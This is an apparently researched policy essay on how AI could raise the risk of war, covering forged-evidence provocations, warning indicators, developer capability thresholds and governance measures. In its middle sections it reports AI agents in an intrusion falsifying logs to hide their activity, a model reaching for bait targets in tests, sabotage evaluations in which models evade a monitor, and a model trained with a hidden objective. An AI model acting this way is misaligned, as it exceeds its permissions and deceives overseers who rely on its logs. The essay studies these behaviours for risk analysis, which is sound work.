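*AI takeoff and nuclear war* explains how competition could lead to war even between governments that understand their situation. A takeoff is a period when AI automates research and technology advances much faster than before. The leading state might soon be able to overpower everyone else, and it can't convincingly promise not to, so a state that is falling behind may attack while it still can. Faster progress also gives each side more secrets worth hiding, which makes it harder to judge a rival's strength.

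A third party could exploit this fear by forging evidence that one government's laboratory was months from an overwhelming advantage. The forgery would be difficult to disprove, because the accused government would not want to open its laboratory to inspection. Even if the forgery did not start a war, it might lead the other side to speed up its own programme and skip some of the tests. The harm could then come years later from a misaligned system, and an inquiry might never connect it with the forger.

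The essay starts from a rough guess that AI might be equally likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold or to raise it tenfold. The average of a tenth and ten is about five, so AI would raise the expected risk about fivefold even if the direction of its effect were completely uncertain. The essay reaches no conclusion on whether misaligned systems, permanent totalitarian rule or nuclear war is the biggest risk from AI.

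War can also make the other pathways worse. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) observes that conflict erodes the trust and cooperation that countries need to deal with other global threats. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that a nuclear war would not slow down dangerous AI, because most technology would survive and the remaining powers would be more frightened and hostile, with more reason to rush AI development. Weapons can also be used together, and RAND's report notes that a pathogen would not have to be as lethal if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

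Kempkey and colleagues warn that adding up estimates for separate pathways gives too low a total when the pathways reinforce one another and too high a total when they share a cause. For example, the spread of AI skills is in both their great-power and terrorism models, so an analyst who added the two might count it twice. They do not try to estimate which effect is larger.

The invented figures for internal error illustrate how this affects a ranking. Suppose a provoker hears about one of the five false reports each year and forges evidence that seems to confirm it, making leaders four times as likely to act on it. The expected number of wars rises from 0.0025 to 0.004 a year. Stopping the provoker would remove about 38 per cent of the risk. Eliminating the errors would remove all of it, because the provoker would have no false report to confirm. The two shares add up to 138 per cent because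 some of the risk is counted in both, and a survey that makes respondents divide 100 per cent among misuse, accident and war cannot record that overlap.

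## Early-warning signs

Nobody can say with confidence how likely each pathway is, so it helps to identify indicators, which are observable changes that should raise or lower the estimates. To be useful, an indicator has to appear early enough to act on and distinguish one pathway from another.

Few candidate signs do all of this. State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* proposes watching for an emergency session of the United Nations Security Council, or urgent NATO consultations, in response to a particular deepfake or attack by AI agents. Anyone could observe such a meeting, and it would show that governments had begun to treat AI as a matter of war and peace, but it would come after the incident, too late to be a warning.

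It is important to separate the pathways because they call for different responses. A government whose analysts keep passing on chatbot errors needs to check their work. If a foreign forger is giving those analysts false material, the government also needs to find the forger and perhaps warn its rival. A rise in false reports would not show which was happening.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an intelligence service examines 100,000 suspicious cases, such as leaked recordings and computer intrusions, and 100 of them are real plots to provoke a war. A warning sign that appears in 90 per cent of real plots and 5 per cent of innocent cases would flag 90 plots and 4,995 innocent cases, so only about 2 per cent of the flagged cases would be real plots.

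The sign is still 18 times as likely to appear in a plot as in an innocent case. It raises the chance of a plot from 0.1 per cent to 1.8 per cent, which is enough to justify a closer look but not a military alert. If the signs were independent, a second sign of the same accuracy would raise the chance to about 24 per cent, and a third to about 85 per cent. Three reports that all go back to one forged recording count as a single sign. For half the alarms to be true with only one sign, the service would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent.

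American missile warning dealt with this problem by checking possible threats in stages. The 1,152 Cold War false alarms mentioned earlier were only the cases that reached the second stage. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that NORAD held more than 20,000 first-stage conferences in the same period. The first stage screened out about 94 per cent of the cases, so only the rest needed a fuller evaluation.

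A service looking for provocations could copy the stages, but it would learn more slowly than NORAD did. A real missile would have arrived within about half an hour, so NORAD soon knew that each alarm had been false. A suspicious recording may remain unexplained for years, and the service might never find out its false-alarm rate.

### Five variables that the pathways share

Kempkey and colleagues identify five variables that recur across their pathways from smaller wars to catastrophe. They prioritise these for research and intervention because a change in one would affect several pathways. Existing data cover part of each variable, although the paper does not set out a monitoring programme.

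**The quality of the information environment** affects whether rivals can trust what they learn in a crisis and negotiate a way out. Fact-checkers can measure part of it. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots on false claims circulating that June, and 94 of the 330 answers (28 per cent) contained provably false information. The chatbots most often repeated the claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. The British charity Full Fact spent five months putting claims it was checking to chatbots and found 39 major errors, including answers that wrongly placed footage in Iran or Israel. These tests concentrate on doubtful claims, so they don't give an error rate for ordinary questions, but repeating them with the same method could reveal a trend. The United Nations could also repeat a survey in which 75 per cent of its peacekeepers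 said disinformation affected their safety.

**Shorter decision times** leave less room for human judgement. During exercises, armed forces could time how long their staff take to get from a warning to a recommendation. Outsiders have only partial information. Kempkey and colleagues cite a Ukrainian official's figure of about 12,000 Russian targets flagged by one AI system each week, more than one a minute. The time available to review each target depends on how many people review them, and that number is not public.

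**Great powers' perception of threat** is hard to measure directly, so researchers count the crises and wars that contribute to it. One academic database records 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, about five a year. Another counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. About 5 per cent of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of international conflict, so it makes sense to watch a few rivalries closely. But crisis counts usually appear well after the events, and a leader can feel threatened without any visible crisis.

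The spread of capabilities leaves physical evidence. Investigators who took apart Russian Lancet drones found Nvidia computer modules, which the drones use to recognise targets in the last phase of flight. The spread of software capabilities can already be tracked using AISI's estimate of how many months open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking.

**The erosion of norms** is visible in states' doctrine and actions. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*, Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute writes that officials across the nine nuclear-armed states increasingly make nuclear threats. Some of those states have widened the circumstances in which they would consider using nuclear weapons. Researchers could track both changes through public documents and speeches. They could also count conventional attacks on nuclear forces, such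 as the Ukrainian drone operation of June 2025 that, by Wan's account, damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers. He thinks the operation could have ended far worse if Moscow had seen it as a deliberate Western attempt to undermine its nuclear forces.

These variables appeal to Kempkey and colleagues because they affect the risk from several pathways, but that also makes them poor at distinguishing one pathway from another. Shorter decision times, for example, increase the danger from a forgery, a software error and an arms race alike. A government can use these variables to judge whether to prepare, but it needs other evidence to determine which threat to prepare for.

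### What developers can see

AI companies test their models against capability thresholds, which are levels of skill that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. A model meets the first if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It meets the second if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

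On 7 August 2026, OpenAI first said that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the level on 1 September and announced the model's release two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026). In the meantime, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened its safeguards, so the indicator led to action. But outsiders had only 27 days between the first public warning and the release. OpenAI gave them some further protection by limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

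The threshold covers both misuse and misalignment, and OpenAI plans for both, since a hostile user could direct the model's skills or the model could use them without authorisation. To assess misalignment, OpenAI needs to know what a model does when nobody asks it to misbehave. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, which OpenAI ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never tried. Astra's result is encouraging evidence about one kind of misbehaviour, but OpenAI designed and ran the test, and a model might behave differently where the temptation is less familiar.

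Anthropic has thresholds for how much its AI models can help people make chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons (Anthropic, 2026). CB-2 concerns novel weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, a well-resourced team could use a CB-2 model in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon.

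Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and even Haiku 5.5, its fastest small model, as having CB-1 capabilities. The label therefore no longer distinguishes its strongest models from its cheaper ones, though applying it to a small model is some evidence that the capability is spreading. The label is a judgement Anthropic makes to choose safeguards, and it doesn't measure how much a model would help a real attacker.

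Anthropic judges that none of the three has crossed CB-2, but a yes-or-no threshold can hide movement towards it. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reported that the related Mythos 5 model had not crossed CB-2 either, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". That caveat was a better early warning than the unchanged result. MCNAIR notes that the CB-2 assessment depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work, which makes it harder to repeat for every new model.

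Monitoring accounts can reveal what people are trying to do, which capability tests cannot. In *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, Lyngaas describes a law enforcement official who, according to OpenAI, used the chatbot like a diary to document an alleged covert campaign against Chinese dissidents abroad. Operatives allegedly posed as American immigration officials to warn one dissident in the United States that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI found this small-scale false-flag operation because the official wrote about it in ChatGPT, and a more careful official would have left much less evidence.

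OpenAI now looks at more context when it monitors users it considers high-risk. It warns that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. A mistaken interruption briefly delays a user, so a company can tolerate many more false alarms than a government deciding whether to mobilise.

### What governments and insiders can see

Armed forces are best placed to count near misses. The public cannot tell from leaks like the one about the Chinese ship whether such errors are becoming more common. A military could log every false AI-assisted report and record whether a colleague caught it, whether it reached commanders, and whether forces moved. A rising total might only mean that staff had become more willing to report mistakes. A rise in the share that reached commanders would be more worrying, but outsiders would see it only if the law required disclosure.

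Forged material in intelligence channels is the most specific sign of engineered conflict, because a software error seldom produces a deliberately altered recording with a false history. Even then, the forger might be a hoaxer or a propagandist working for the rival. The evidence that a third party was trying to provoke a conflict would be much stronger if each rival had received forgeries that blamed the other. Neither government could discover this alone, and each would be reluctant to show the other what its intelligence service had collected.

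Satellites can detect bombers dispersing and submarines leaving port, so changes in alert posture are partly visible, but changes in who may order a launch usually stay secret. These signs show how little room for error a state has left itself, whatever the source of the error, though in a crisis they may come too late.

The three risk factors that Davidson and colleagues describe suggest warning signs of misuse by a domestic faction: exclusive access to the best models, military systems trained to obey a person without a clear rule on illegal orders, and unrecorded changes to a model's training. Employees, auditors and procurement officers are most likely to notice these signs. Ordinary security also limits access, so a leader who exempts himself from the restrictions he imposes on others is a more telling sign than restricted access alone.

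Secret changes to a model would be harder to spot. Anthropic tests whether its models can commit sabotage, such as creating secret access to a computer, without an automated monitor detecting it while they do an assigned job. On one test in which the monitor could not read the models' reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 per cent of the time and Haiku 5.5 6 per cent. Haiku almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. The test does not involve a faction, but it suggests that an inspector who saw only a system's actions could miss a good deal of sabotage.

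| Indicator | Pathway | Who can observe it | Availability in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims repeated by chatbots | Several | Fact-checkers | Public, irregular |
| Time from warning to decision | Several | Armed forces | Mostly secret |
| Crises, wars and nuclear threats | Several | Academic researchers | Public, often delayed |
| Lag of open-weight models | Misuse | AISI, other testers | Public estimates |
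| Critical cyber level | Misuse, misalignment | OpenAI | Public, self-reported |
| CB-1 and CB-2 | Misuse | Anthropic | Public, self-reported |
| Agents' behaviour in baited tests | Misalignment | Developers | Selected results |
| Suspicious accounts | Misuse | Developers | Selected cases |
| Near misses | Accident | Armed forces | Occasional leaks |
| Forgeries in intelligence channels | Engineered conflict | Intelligence services | Almost entirely secret |
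| Alert posture and launch authority | Several | Governments, satellite analysts | Partly public |
| Exclusive control or unrecorded changes | Seizure of power | Employees, auditors | No routine reporting |

Outsiders can follow general conditions and the progress of AI models fairly well, but they have almost no access to the sign that would best identify a provoked war.

### Provokers can hide the signs or plant them

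The earlier calculation applies only if plotters do nothing about the warning sign. Suppose they learn what the service is looking for, and the sign now appears in only 20 per cent of real plots. The share of alarms that are true falls from about 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The absence of an alarm also becomes less reassuring, because it now lowers the chance of a plot from one in 1,000 to only about one in 1,200, rather than to about one in 9,500.

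A provoker can also create false alarms. If planted clues doubled the number of innocent cases that set off the original sign, fewer than 1 per cent of alarms would be true, and tired analysts might start to ignore them. The provoker could instead want the alarm to be believed. A government that raised its nuclear alert whenever it found a certain kind of intrusion would give a third party a simple way to frighten that government's rival. An indicator should therefore lead first to checks against sources the provoker is unlikely to control, not directly to military action.

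Misaligned systems could also conceal warning signs. War would make this easier, and it could keep people from acting even on clear signs. Kempkey and colleagues expect regulators in conflict zones to have trouble learning about a failure, establishing that an AI system caused it, and getting the authority or physical access to shut the system down.

Weaknesses in the likely targets are harder for a third party to hide, because the targets can measure them without finding the provoker. Two rival governments can each test how many minutes their leaders would have for a decision, how often a false report gets past their analysts, and whether the hotline between them works. These tests would show how much damage a plot or an ordinary error could do, but would provide little evidence of whether anyone was plotting.

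## Governance responses

Someone who wants to provoke a war by deception needs the tools to do it, leaders who believe the deception, and a victim who acts before learning the truth. Governments and companies could prevent the war by removing any one of these. Much of their effort so far has gone into restricting the tools, which works better against terrorists and hackers than against forgers, whose tools are already widely available.

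### Keeping dangerous capabilities from hostile users

Under staged access, a developer gives a powerful model to a few vetted organisations first and widens access later. The early users can repair important software before attackers get the same help. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI did it with Astra's most advanced cyber functions in September. The head start is short, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months. Small hospitals and waterworks are unlikely to be among the first users, but a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

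Companies can check customers' identities before giving them access to risky functions. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity before using some of its models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies identify foreign customers who rent computing power, but it had not adopted the rule when the Biden administration left office. A state intelligence service can get around such checks by setting up a convincing front company. The checks are more likely to stop the disturbed individuals who, in Amodei's view, might gain the most from AI.

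The large developers all monitor their customers for misuse. Automated filters block or flag requests, and staff investigate and ban accounts. This monitoring often catches misuse late, as it did with the missile-building cell in Yemen. A user who splits a project across sessions, as that cell did, could also split it across companies. Developers can respond by linking each user's sessions and sharing warnings with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats.

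None of these measures works if someone steals the model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) proposed five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the most capable states. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judge that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Reaching the highest level would be slow and expensive, and a company that tried alone might fall behind its rivals. The middle levels would still keep out criminals and small groups, whom the threat of retaliation deters least.

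Screening DNA orders can stop a biological plot even after the plotters have obtained advice from AI. The company making the DNA compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks the buyer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have done this voluntarily since 2009. A 2024 US framework required recipients of federal research funding to buy from companies that screen, and a May 2025 executive order called for the framework to be revised. AI can also help people evade screening. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their collaborators reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins could get past existing screening software. After they updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

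The remaining weakness is sellers that do not screen orders. Suppose four in five sellers screen and catch 97 per cent of dangerous orders. They would stop about 78 per cent of attackers who chose a seller at random (0.8 × 0.97), but none of those who sought out a seller that doesn't screen. Legally requiring every seller to screen would do more than improving the software at sellers that already do.

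### The dispute over open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer stage access, check customers, monitor use or withdraw the model, and users can retrain the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. People who want restrictions argue that releasing a dangerous model therefore can't be undone. Their opponents reply that the relevant risk is what an open model adds to the risk from search engines, textbooks and closed models, and that independent researchers and poorly funded defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. Open weights also make it harder for one company or government to have exclusive access to powerful AI, and such exclusive access makes a coup easier.

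In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring instead. That conclusion needs revisiting because it predates AISI's 2026 measurement of a narrow gap in hacking ability. But a ban in one country would only delay the spread of a capability until developers elsewhere published an equivalent.

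Developers could also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with text about hazardous biology. The resulting model resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, though it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering would be harder for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

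The case for restricting open models is strongest in biology, where defence is hardest. It is much weaker for deepfakes. Capable deepfake software is already public, so restricting future open models would do little to stop the deepfake plots in Johnson's scenarios.

### Checking what reaches leaders

If forgers will always have tools, governments have to get better at recognising forgeries. A source label on an intelligence report would record which claims came from an AI system and which documents that system used, and it would stay attached when somebody rewrote the report. With the Chinese ship, commanders would have seen from such a label that a chatbot had identified the cargo. In an independent check, a second analyst would have read the original manifest instead of another summary of it. The labels could be modelled on Content Credentials, an industry standard that attaches a signed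 record of a file's origin and edits.

Marking claims whose origin somebody has confirmed would be more useful than labelling AI-generated material, because forgers will not label their forgeries and staff will stop noticing an AI label if nearly every report carries one. A commander could then refuse to use force based on an unmarked claim until an independent source supported it. The delay would be acceptable before boarding a ship, but much harder to accept when radar shows incoming missiles.

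Dumbacher wants the United States and other nuclear powers to keep people in control of missile early-warning systems until engineers can prevent AI hallucinations and spoofing. This goes further than the existing American promise to keep a human in the decision to launch. But people also make mistakes, and software might detect something a tired officer missed. One compromise would be to let AI flag an alarm as possibly false but never raise one alone. That would reduce false alarms, but an enemy who fooled the software could hide a real attack. The officer would therefore still need to see the raw data and be able to overrule the software.

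Johnson's own proposals, in his article for the Modern War Institute, fall into three groups:

- Hardening nuclear weapons and their networks, for example through risk analysis and protection against cyberattack.
- Improving command and control with backup systems, stricter launch procedures and authentication codes.
- Containing errors after they occur, through staff training and collective monitoring of events.

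Nuclear states already take some of these measures, though they keep most of the details secret. Hardening systems makes a disguised intrusion more difficult but doesn't stop a fake video from reaching a president's phone. Authentication codes stop an impostor from giving an order, but not a real president who has been deceived. Measures that contain errors are therefore the most relevant to a provoked war. Johnson suggests that social media could help to verify official assessments and spread accurate information quickly. This is risky because the forger may be using the same platforms.

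Johnson concedes that no combination of measures can eliminate the danger, and warns that technical fixes may create new weaknesses in already complex systems. He also doubts the value of a ban on cyber operations against nuclear command, because it would do little to stop non-state groups or hackers working for a state. But if the nuclear powers kept to such a ban, a government that found an intruder in its warning network would have more reason to suspect a third party. There would also be fewer intrusions by rivals for it to misread.

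### Slowing escalation

If a deception succeeds, delaying the response is the last chance to prevent a war. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued what Dumbacher calls "twin statements" that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statements were political and provided no means of inspection. Two years later Donald Trump and Xi extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him on 20 November 2026 as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

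TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would carry out this understanding or monitor compliance. They would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do. An officer who approves a machine's list in a few seconds is involved but would not catch a forgery. Governments also give up little by making the commitment, because few of them want a machine to start a war by itself.

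Hotlines let leaders question evidence before they act on it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A hostile third party might cause such interference. The United States and China have a defence telephone link but no equivalent treaty, and the link helps only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At their September 2026 summit the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

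Under joint attribution, rivals would investigate a suspicious attack together or have experts they both trust investigate it. RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017) proposed an international consortium of independent experts, excluding governments, to attribute major cyberattacks, but no one has created an organization with that authority. Soviet arms negotiators went much further in 1970, when they suggested that the two superpowers act together against any third nuclear power that tried to provoke a war. The Nixon administration refused because it saw the proposal as an alliance against China.

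Comparing evidence about an attack commits two governments to less than joint action would, and it could reveal that someone had framed each to the other. Intelligence services will object that sharing evidence reveals how they collected it. They could exchange technical traces of an intrusion without naming their sources, but the work might still take days, so joint attribution is unlikely to stop a launch that happens within minutes. It could discourage a provoker with territory to lose, because exposure would be dangerous for the provoker even after the event.

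### The AI-incident channel since September 2026

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a new channel between the United States and China for incidents involving AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence". The American statement refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before the summit, Bessent said that the two sides were discussing rogue AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups (Arab48, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*, 2026). One of Johnson's scenarios is an attack by a non-state group that looks like the work of a government, so the channel could help the two governments avoid a provoked war as well as respond to accidents.

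The White House document did not say which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would trigger it. On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

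Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Back in Washington, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He, Xi and Vladimir Putin also agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Neither this account nor Bessent's remarks on 20 November mention the channel opening, so on the public record it is still a plan.

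In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each country first needs a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then the two must agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should quickly be told of any incident involving nuclear command.

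Triolo's first point may matter most. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and VOA reports that the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Washington could not have explained the attack over any channel until OpenAI understood it. Beijing might also have assumed that Washington was lying. A record of honest reports about small incidents would make that assumption less likely, and both governments would have to start building it before a crisis.

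### Limiting what a domestic faction can do

Hotlines and joint investigations offer little protection when the plotter leads the government or the AI company. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose safeguards against each of the three conditions that make an AI-enabled coup easier. To prevent singular loyalty, developers and governments would require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. To detect secret loyalties, outside auditors would examine models and their training, and strict security would stop any one person from altering a model alone. To prevent exclusive access, several bodies would share access to the most capable systems, and developers would have to disclose what those systems can do and who uses them.

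Some companies already publish rules for how their models should behave and test them for sabotage. It is less clear whether an audit can find a loyalty that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model with a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The result is encouraging but limited, because the model was trained to please its graders, not to be loyal to a plotter with his own AI workforce. It also gives auditors a practical reason to insist on full access.

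Sharing control of a powerful model adds risk, because each extra body that has the model is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. But a legislature, a court system and an independent auditor could each check the executive without anyone publishing the weights for everyone to use. Armies may also object that robots that refuse orders could fail in battle. The strongest reply is that soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, though ambiguous orders in a constitutional crisis would remain a problem.

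None of this would stop a leader from staging a cyberattack to claim emergency powers. Preventing that would require investigators outside the leader's control and emergency powers that expire unless the legislature renews them. Many constitutions already have such limits, but few were written with faked evidence of an emergency in mind.

### Threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects

States might also try to prevent a dangerous race by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to give its first owner overwhelming power. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed about to succeed, and states that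 expected this would be discouraged from trying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres.

No state has publicly adopted Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), though its supporters think something like it would emerge without a treaty. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence tempts states to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not they adopt MAIM, and that agreed warnings, inspections and limits would make that temptation less dangerous. The clearest limit it proposes is on fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight.

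Critics doubt that states could tell when a rival had crossed the limit. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. States could also miss a real advance, because a breakthrough in algorithms might leave few visible signs. Wildeford and Delaney add that American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so sabotage could start the war it was supposed to prevent. If projects became hard to hack, states could enforce the regime only by threatening missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

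A third party could exploit such a regime by forging evidence that a rival's laboratory had begun fully automated research, to provoke a preventive attack. Arnold worries instead about states that spread false information to hide their own progress. The third party could also sabotage a laboratory and leave clues that point to a rival. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods of operation.

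Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a project whoever the saboteur is. This is right about the incentive to start a project, but it does not help a government decide whom to punish after its data centre fails, and a public threat makes the rival an obvious suspect. Suppose that without such a threat, investigators would think the rival and a third party equally likely to be responsible, and that they find clues three times as likely if the rival did it. They would be 75 per cent sure of the rival's guilt. If the rival had announced that it sabotages such projects, and investigators therefore began by thinking it nine times as likely as the third party to be responsible, the same clues would make them 96 per cent sure. These numbers are invented, but the announcement would make it easier for a third party to frame the rival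 whatever the exact figures.

The regime leaves more time for checks than a missile warning does. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have automated research taking months to years to reach superintelligence, and inspections during that time could expose a forged report. States could also agree to claim any sabotage they carried out, which would make an unclaimed attack suspicious. But covert sabotage is one of the options that make the threat usable, and few states would give it up. MAIM might be safer than an unregulated race if inspections work, but otherwise it would give a third party a new way to start a war.

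Other strategists would make AI projects harder to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict with a more resilient AI industry, modelled on the Cold War forces that stabilised the superpowers' rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. This approach handles false flags better, because a government that can survive a strike on its laboratories has less reason to retaliate in a hurry. It also fits better with securing model weights, since a laboratory that stays open to foreign sabotage may also be open to theft. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, warn against hardening projects in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation.

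### Which rules are binding

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest binding instrument. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models, including open-weight ones, must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can demand information, order a model off the market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption includes warning systems and most of the settings in which a forgery could start a war.

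In the United States, most of the binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). These laws could supply some of the domestic reporting that Triolo thinks the incident channel needs, but neither state can regulate the Pentagon's use of AI or represent the country in a crisis.

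The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The US–China statements on human control and the incident channel are also political commitments, with no penalty for breaking them. The law therefore constrains companies far more than governments, although governments would make the decisions that turn a provocation into a war.

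No measure helps against every pathway. The table gives a rough judgement of where each would make the most difference.

| Measure | Provoked war | Terrorism and other outside misuse | Seizure of power | Accident | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access and customer checks | Some | Strong | None | Little | Little |
| Misuse monitoring | Some | Strong | Little | Little | Some |
| Security of model weights | Some | Strong | Some | Little | Some |
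| DNA-order screening | None | Strong, biology only | None | Little | Some, biology only |
| Source labels and independent checks | Strong | Little | Some | Strong | Some |
| Human control of warning systems | Some | None | None | Strong | Some |
| Hotlines and incident channel | Strong | Little | None | Strong | Some |
| Joint attribution | Strong | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Little | Little | Strong | Little | Strong |
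| Shared control of the best models | Little | Could increase risk | Strong | Little | Little |

Source checks and hotlines are the best measures for a government worried about a war started by mistake, because they work whether a forger, a chatbot or a runaway agent caused the alarm. DNA screening is the narrowest measure, but it can stop a dangerous order no matter who or what placed it. Audits that give outsiders full access to a model could reveal both loyalties that a plotter hid in it and aims that nobody intended.
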